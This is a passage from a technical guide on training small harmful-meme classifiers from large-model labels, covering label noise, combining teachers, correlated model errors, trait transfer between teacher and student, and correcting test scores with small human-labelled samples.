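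People also changed labels in both directions, moving 15.2% of requests from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. If half the requests were truly harmful, the original labels had an m of about 0.30 and an f of about 0.25, which moves the decision point only from 0.50 to 0.56. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about a teacher that consistently misses clear insults in one language.

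### Combining several teachers

Another way to improve the labels is to have several models label every image and combine their answers. A majority vote counts every model equally. Snorkel, a program for combining unreliable labels, instead estimates how reliable each model is without using any correct labels, and gives more weight to the more reliable models.

It can do this because accurate models tend to agree with one another. Take three models whose errors are independent, each equally accurate on harmful and harmless images, and suppose the two categories are equally common. Let a be twice a model's accuracy minus 1, so that guessing gives 0 and perfection gives 1. For models 1 and 2, the share of images on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree is

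c₁₂ = a₁ × a₂

The other two pairs give similar equations, and solving all three gives

a₁ = √(c₁₂ × c₁₃ / c₂₃)

Suppose models 1 and 2 agree on 74% of images, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. Then the values of c are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, and a₁ is 0.8, so model 1 is right 90% of the time. The same method gives 80% for model 2 and 70% for model 3. Snorkel handles more models by adjusting the weight it gives each one until the observed pattern of votes is as likely as possible. It then assigns each image a probability for each label.

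Suppose that models 2 and 3 are both right 70% of the time but make exactly the same mistakes. They agree on every image, so c₂₃ is 1, and each agrees with model 1 on 66%. The formula then gives an estimated accuracy of 66% for model 1, which is actually the best of the three, and 100% for the other two. Snorkel can allow for correlations between particular pairs of models. But if all the models misread the same slang, their votes look the same as if they were all right.

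In *Combining Vision-Language Models and Weak Supervision for Nuanced Vision Classification Tasks*, Tousi, Demby's and colleagues (2025) tried Snorkel with seven downloadable vision-language models, then trained small networks on frozen CLIP or ResNet features.

| Accuracy | Hateful Memes | Satellite images, ten types of land |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Snorkel's combined labels | 0.58 | 0.62 |
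| Student on ResNet features | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Student on CLIP features | 0.53 | 0.68 |

On the memes, combining the models didn't beat the best single one, which scored 0.59. Tousi and colleagues emphasise that their CLIP student had the highest F1, at 0.66, but it flagged nearly nine in ten memes as hateful, and flagging all of them would have scored about the same. The combined labels had an m of about 0.48 and, by my estimate from the reported scores, an f of about 0.34. At those rates, q′ would be 0.52 for a certainly hateful meme and 0.34 for a certainly harmless one, which leaves the student little to learn from.

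On the satellite images, the CLIP student beat the labels it learned from by 6 points. This fits Lang and colleagues' account, because pictures of forests or lakes look alike and CLIP places them close together, so correct labels can outweigh scattered mistakes. This may not work as well for memes, since a hateful meme and a harmless one may share a picture and differ by one word.

Tousi and colleagues also report that their combined labels scored higher than Modeling Collaborator's on its 14 everyday concepts, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.76 compared with 0.66. But the scores they list for Modeling Collaborator match the averages that Toubal and colleagues published for student models trained on its labels, so they seem to have compared their own labels with the student models' predictions.

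### How often models share errors

Several recent studies suggest that language models share many of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if each had picked a wrong answer at random. More accurate models, even those from different companies, shared more of their errors.

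Voting can do worse than relying on one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer for 98.4% of the questions, but a wrong answer often won the vote.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, express the problem as a number of independent judges. If n models have an average correlation ρ between their errors, they provide about as much evidence as

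n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For ten judgements from five small models, each prompted in two ways, ρ was 0.21, so the ten were worth about 3.5. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of the text comparisons in one test, but their ρ was 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.4. When one of them was wrong, each of the others was wrong too roughly 60% of the time.

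Combining weaker models with strong ones added more independent evidence but didn't always improve the vote. On general questions, the three leading models reached 93.3% by majority vote, while a mixed group of 11 reached 91.5%. On a safety dataset, the mixed group did better, by 71.3% to 68.0%. Hossain and colleagues therefore suggest using a small set of trusted labels to find shared errors and choose a voting method.

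These studies tested labels for text rather than images. But most of the models in the five-country meme study also matched American opinion better than Indian opinion, so a vote among them would probably keep that bias.

### Filtering doubtful labels and adding human ones

A team can also look for images whose labels are likely to be wrong, then remove them from the training set or have people label them. Removing them is cheaper, and Lang and colleagues' theory suggests that a student can still learn to classify the removed images if similar ones remain in the training set. But if the team removes nearly every meme in a dialect because the teacher is unsure about it, the student will have few similar examples to learn from.

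*Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to correct doubtful labels without using people. A program finds texts unusually far from others with the same label and suggests alternatives from the labels of nearby texts. A second model chooses among these as training continues. This improved BERT students by about 7% on average. However, Ye and colleagues also found that three language models confused similar categories in similar ways, and nearby texts can't reveal an error if their labels share it.

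Lu and Smith tested two ways of choosing which labels people should replace. One was to rank the teacher's labels by entropy and replace the most uncertain 5% or 25%. The other was to prompt the teacher several times with different examples and replace every label that changed. The table gives the students' macro-F1.

| Training labels | Products | Political manifestos | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
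| All from the 7-billion-parameter teacher | 92.9 | 60.6 | 56.5 |
| Most uncertain labels replaced | 91.9 | 62.5 | 61.4 |
| Changing labels replaced | 95.2 | 78.0 | 74.1 |
| All human | 96.2 | 79.4 | 75.2 |

Replacing the labels that changed was far more effective and nearly closed the gap with human labels. But the comparison didn't hold the number of human labels fixed, so part of the advantage may come from replacing more labels. Prompting the teacher five times costs about five times as much, so a team could try it on a few thousand images first.

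Neither method finds errors that the teacher makes confidently and consistently, so people still need to label a random sample from each language and source.

A few human labels can have little effect if the team simply adds them to the rest. If a share w of the labels for a group of similar images comes from people, the student learns

(1 − w)q′ + wq

For the dialect memes, with q = 0.9 and q′ = 0.27, the student's estimate passes 0.5 only when w is above about 37%. Adding 100 human labels to 1,000 from the teacher makes w 9% and raises the estimate to 0.33. Counting each human label six times during training would raise it to 0.51. The team could also discard the teacher's labels for the dialect and train only on the human ones, but 100 may be too few.

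Replacing only the labels that are likely to be wrong is more efficient. The teacher in this example never flags harmless memes in the dialect, so people can skip the memes it flagged and check the ones it labeled harmless. If a teacher flags too many memes, people should check the flagged ones first.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student can also pick up traits of its teacher that have nothing to do with the labels. Cloud and colleagues (2025), as summarised in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), instructed a model to love cats and had it write sequences of numbers. A student trained on those numbers sometimes came to prefer cats too. Their explanation requires the teacher and student to start from the same model. This isn't true of GPT-4V and Qwen2-VL, or of any teacher paired with a small image classifier, but it would be true if a team trained a copy of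 its own downloadable teacher. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found that the effect can occur without a shared starting model, but is much weaker. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than any student in a control group, and the median increase among them was 35 percentage points. With different architectures, the figures were 14% and 2.5 points. Tang and colleagues also cite experiments in which preferences passed between model families through ordinary prose, so written explanations are probably a greater risk than yes-or-no labels. None of these experiments used image labels, and for a meme classifier, the teacher's ordinary labelling errors are a much larger concern.

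## Testing the small model on labels its teacher did not write

A student that repeats its teacher's mistakes loses no marks for them on a test that the teacher also labelled. Two numbers limit how misleading the score can be. Let a be the share of test images on which the student matches the teacher, and t the share on which the teacher matches people. A perfect copy of the teacher would have an accuracy of t against people. A real student differs from the teacher on a share 1 − a of the images and, with yes/no labels, each difference either corrects a mistake or introduces one. If x is the share of images on which the student corrects the teacher, its accuracy against people is

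s = t + x − (1 − a − x) = a + t − 1 + 2x

The student can't correct more labels than the teacher got wrong, or more than the two disagree on. So s lies between |a + t − 1| and 1 − |a − t|.

In the Singapore project, the student matched GPT-4V's labels on 80.6% of the test memes (a = 0.806), but nobody measured how often GPT-4V matched people (t). If GPT-4V matched people on 75% of the memes, the student's accuracy against people could be anywhere from 56% to 94%. It would be 65% if the student was as likely to differ from GPT-4V when GPT-4V was right as when it was wrong. If GPT-4V matched people on 95%, the range would be 76% to 86%.

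A test labelled by the teacher can even rank two students in the wrong order. Suppose the teacher mislabels 250 of 1,000 test images.

| | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's mistakes repeated | 200 | 100 |
| Teacher's mistakes corrected | 50 | 150 |
| New mistakes on the other 750 images | 50 | 50 |
| Score on the teacher's labels | 90% | 80% |
| Score on human labels | 75% | 85% |

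Student A might be a large model that learned to recognise the kinds of meme its teacher gets wrong, while Student B might be a simpler model that could not. When scored against the teacher's labels, all 150 of Student B's corrections count as errors.

Testing the student on its teacher's labels is still useful for catching faults in training, because it takes almost no effort. With a good teacher, a low score also means the student is inaccurate. For example, a student that matches a 95% accurate teacher on only 60% of images can't be more than 65% accurate.

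### Correcting the score with 300 human labels

A team can keep a large, cheap test set labelled by the teacher and use a small human-labelled sample to correct the result. Suppose the student matches the teacher's labels on 80.6% of 10,000 test images. The team then draws another 300 images at random from the same collection, and both the teacher and people label them. On these 300, the student matches the teacher's labels on 80% and the human labels on 71%, so testing against the teacher's labels overstates the student's accuracy by about 9 percentage points. Subtracting 9 points from 80.6% gives a corrected accuracy of 71.6%.

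Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give this method its name and prove that it works without any assumption about how good the machine's labels are. For each image, let f be 1 if the student matches the teacher and 0 if not, and let y be the same for people. With n images that people have labelled and N that only the teacher has, the 95% interval is the corrected accuracy plus or minus

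1.96 × √(Var(f − y) / n + Var(f) / N)

The first term usually matters most, and it depends on how often the teacher's labels differ from the human labels. Suppose they differ on 75 of the 300 images, and the student's prediction matches the teacher's label on 51 of those and the human label on the other 24. The variance of f − y is then 0.242, and the interval is 71.6% ± 5.6 points.

But the 300 human labels alone would have given 71% ± 5.1 points, so the correction made the estimate slightly less precise. With a student like this one, the correction helps only if the teacher and people disagree on less than about a fifth of the images.

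Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this problem by giving the teacher's labels a weight, λ:

accuracy = 71% + λ × (80.6% − 80%)

A weight of 1 gives the plain correction, and a weight of 0 leaves out the teacher's labels. The best weight is Cov(f, y) / ((1 + n/N) × Var(f)), which is about 0.38 here and which the team can estimate from its own data. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased at any fixed weight, even if the machine's labels are biased.

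Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, prefer an older correction. It uses the share of the student's right answers that match the teacher (q₁, here 189 of 213) and the share of its wrong answers that don't (q₀, here 36 of 87):

accuracy = (80.6% + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

| Method | Estimated accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 300 human labels alone | 71.0% | ± 5.1 points |
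| Plain correction | 71.6% | ± 5.6 points |
| Weighted correction | 71.2% | ± 4.8 points |
| Correction with q₀ and q₁ | 73.0% | ± 14 points |

The last interval is so wide because the formula divides by q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is only 0.30 in this example. Lee and colleagues chose the method because it stays valid when the student is right more often in one sample than in the other. The method still requires q₀ and q₁ to be the same in both samples, which is doubtful for memes if the teacher's errors also depend on the language.

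The weighted correction is the best of the four, but it is only about as precise as an estimate from 340 human labels alone. A better teacher would help much more. If the teacher and people disagreed on 5% of images and the student's accuracy was still about 71%, even the plain correction would have an interval of about ± 2.6 points. Matching that with human labels alone would take roughly 1,100 of them.

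Published gains from adding model predictions to human labels are mostly modest. *AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2024) estimated the accuracy of five image classifiers on ImageNet, using each classifier's confidence in its own answers in place of a teacher's labels. This made the estimates about as precise as 50% more human labels would have. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) used 100 human labels to correct a language model's estimates of how common various categories of text were. On misinformation, where the model was 78% accurate, its uncorrected estimate was off by 9 points. The correction removed that bias and had a typical error of 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the human labels alone. On toxicity, where the model was 57% accurate, the typical error was 4.9 points with the correction and 5.0 for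 the human labels alone.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show theoretically that if the labelling model is no more accurate than the model under test, no correction can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. The savings in their experiments were smaller still. A student as accurate as its teacher is therefore one of the hardest to test with few human labels. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026), which works out how many human labels a study needs, still treats expert ratings as the standard for safety judgements.

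### Why the 300 images must be random

The correction assumes that the teacher's labels overstate the student's accuracy by the same amount in the 300 images as in the 10,000. If the team picks memes that are easy to interpret, the overstatement might be only 3 points, and the corrected accuracy would be 77.6%. If it uses memes that users have reported, which may be more contentious, the overstatement might be 20 points and the corrected accuracy 60.6%. The formula's interval around either figure wouldn't reflect the error from choosing the images badly.

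The team also can't reuse the images it used to refine the teacher's instructions. The teacher's labels would match people's labels unusually well on those images, so the correction would be too small.

A random sample can give some images a higher chance of selection than others. Egami and colleagues require only that the team knows each image's chance and that no chance is zero. Suppose 260 of the 10,000 test memes are in Tamil. The team could have people label 100 of those and 200 of the other 9,740. Each Tamil meme in the sample then represents 2.6 memes and each of the others represents 48.7, and the team uses those weights when it averages f − y. But if the team leaves out every violent image to spare the annotators, those images have no chance of selection, and the team can't use weights to estimate how the student handles them.

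### Comparing the student with other classifiers

Each classifier needs its own correction. Suppose a second student, trained on human labels, matches the teacher on 74% of the images in both samples and matches people on 76% of the 300. Scoring against the teacher's labels then understates the second student's accuracy by 2 points. If the team applied the first student's 9-point subtraction to the second student as well, the second student would score 65%, below the first student's 71.6%, although it is actually about 4 points more accurate.

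Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this kind of reversal in real data. Mistral Large graded two models' answers to biology questions, and its q₀ + q₁ − 1 was 0.38 for one model and 0.09 for the other. Using one model's correction for both could produce a confident estimate that the better model was worse.

This mistake is easy to avoid with image labels. People label the image rather than the classifier's answer, so the same 300 human labels can be used to compute a separate correction for each classifier.

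### What to hold back for the test

The human labels should go into three sets before any work starts: one for writing the instructions and choosing the teacher, one for training the student or adjusting its settings, and one for the final test. The first two can overlap if labels are scarce, but the test set must not overlap with either.

Cao, Wu and colleagues explain that they couldn't test their student models on any existing meme collection because they had trained on all of them. If they had set aside a thousand of the Hateful Memes images, they would have had a human-labelled test set without any new labelling, although not one about Singapore.

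The team should also keep whole sources out of training, as the Singapore project did with four Instagram accounts, and remove near-identical pictures from the training set. Holding back the most recent memes as well would show how well the student classifies new jokes, as it will have to when a platform uses it.

Images from one account resemble each other, so a test with only a few accounts is less precise than it looks. If 300 images come equally from four accounts, and the student's results on two images from the same account have a correlation of just 0.02, the effective sample size is

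300 / (1 + 74 × 0.02) ≈ 121

If the team wants to know how the student will do on new accounts, a few images from each of many accounts would make a better test than the same number of labels from fewer accounts.

The results should include overall accuracy and the miss rate and false-alarm rate for each language. A random sample may be too small to measure these rates well. If 10% of images are harmful, 300 random images contain about 30 harmful ones, and a measured miss rate of 30% would have an interval of roughly ±16 points. The team can have people label extra images that the teacher or student flagged, and extra images in each smaller language, then weight them as in the Tamil example.

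### Choosing the cut-off

A student usually produces a score, and the team has to decide how high the score must be before the platform flags an image. Let p be the probability that an image is harmful. Leaving the image up has an expected cost of p times the cost of a miss, and flagging it has an expected cost of 1 − p times the cost of a false alarm. Flagging is cheaper when

p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

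If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off should be 0.2, provided the student's scores are accurate probabilities. The teacher's errors distort those scores, so it is safer to try several cut-offs on human-labelled images and add up the penalties for misses and false alarms. In this invented example, 100 of 1,000 images are harmful, and the penalty is 1 for a false alarm and 4 for a miss.

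| Cut-off | Misses | False alarms | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 | 20 | 94% | 180 |
| 0.3 | 20 | 70 | 91% | 150 |
| 0.1 | 8 | 200 | 79% | 232 |
| Flag nothing | 100 | 0 | 90% | 400 |

The most accurate cut-off isn't the one that does the least harm, because a miss is worse than a false alarm. The team has to estimate how much worse. People will dispute that number, but using a cut-off of 0.5 by default also implies one. The team should choose the cut-off on the second set of human labels, then measure its results on the final test set.

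### Four baselines

The simplest baseline gives every image the most common answer. In the table above, that baseline is 90% accurate, so a student with 91% accuracy is hardly better by that measure, even though it cuts the cost by more than half.

A second baseline is the same kind of student trained on the available human labels, which shows whether the teacher's labels added anything. The comparison is fair only if the team puts the same effort into choosing settings and a cut-off for both students. When human labels are scarce, the student trained on the teacher's labels will probably do better, as it did in Pangakis and Wolken's comparison with 250 human labels. With a few thousand good human labels, the student trained on those could do better instead.

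If the student is a vision-language model that can answer without training, it is also worth testing the untrained version on labels the teacher did not write. The Singapore team compared the trained and untrained student only on GPT-4V's labels, so some of the gain from training may have come from learning GPT-4V's mistakes.

The hardest baseline to beat is a cheap, current vision-language model that labels the test images directly, using the same written definition. Pangakis and Wolken made a similar comparison with text. Across their 14 tasks, the median difference in F1 between GPT-4 and students trained on its labels was only 0.006, so the main argument for training a student was cost. They estimate that using GPT-4 to label 6.2 million tweets on four questions would have cost nearly $9,000.

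That argument is weaker now. At the rates Ghiasvand and colleagues estimated for Qwen3.8-27B, a million one-digit answers would cost roughly $70 to $180, so a student would save little money for a platform that receives only a million images a year.

### When an old set of labels becomes obsolete

A better model can make the old teacher's labels no longer worth training on, but a test labelled by the old teacher will hide this. Suppose a new model matches human labels on 85% of images, the old teacher matches them on 75%, and their errors are independent. The new model will then match the old teacher on 0.85 × 0.75 + 0.15 × 0.25, or 67.5%, of images. The student from the earlier example scores 80.6% on the same test, about 13 points higher than the new model, even though it scores about 13 points lower against human labels.

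If the new model is cheap enough to run on every image, the team no longer needs the student or the labels that trained it. If it isn't, the old labels may still be limiting the student's performance, as Cao, Wu and colleagues warned. Comparing the student with its untrained version would show whether they are. The images and any human labels are still useful.

Before relabelling everything, a team can compare the old labels with the new model's on human-labelled images outside the final test set. Only the images where the two labels differ affect the gap in accuracy. If the new model is right and the old label wrong on 40 of 300 images, and the old label is right and the new model wrong on 16, the new labels are 8 points more accurate, with an interval of about ± 4.8 points. The team could then relabel a random 5,000 training images and train two students on them, one with each set of labels.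 If the new labels produce a clearly better student, it is worth relabelling the rest.

Labelling is now a small part of the cost. At Ghiasvand and colleagues' estimated rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, new yes/no labels for all 112,277 Singapore memes would cost roughly $70 to $160, compared with about $1,900 for GPT-4V's labels and explanations. Paying people to check the new labels could easily cost more than generating them.

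Like a new model, a change to the platform's definition of harm is a reason to relabel, because even labels that were accurate follow the old definition. The team may be able to relabel only the images that the change affects, such as every meme about a newly protected group.

Relabelling old memes can't teach the student jokes that depend on newer slang or events. Having people label a few hundred randomly chosen new images every few months would show whether accuracy is falling. If the student does worse on the new images but as well as before on the old ones, the team should collect and label recent memes. If the new model is better in English but no better in Tamil, the team can use it to relabel the English memes and spend the annotation budget on Tamil speakers.
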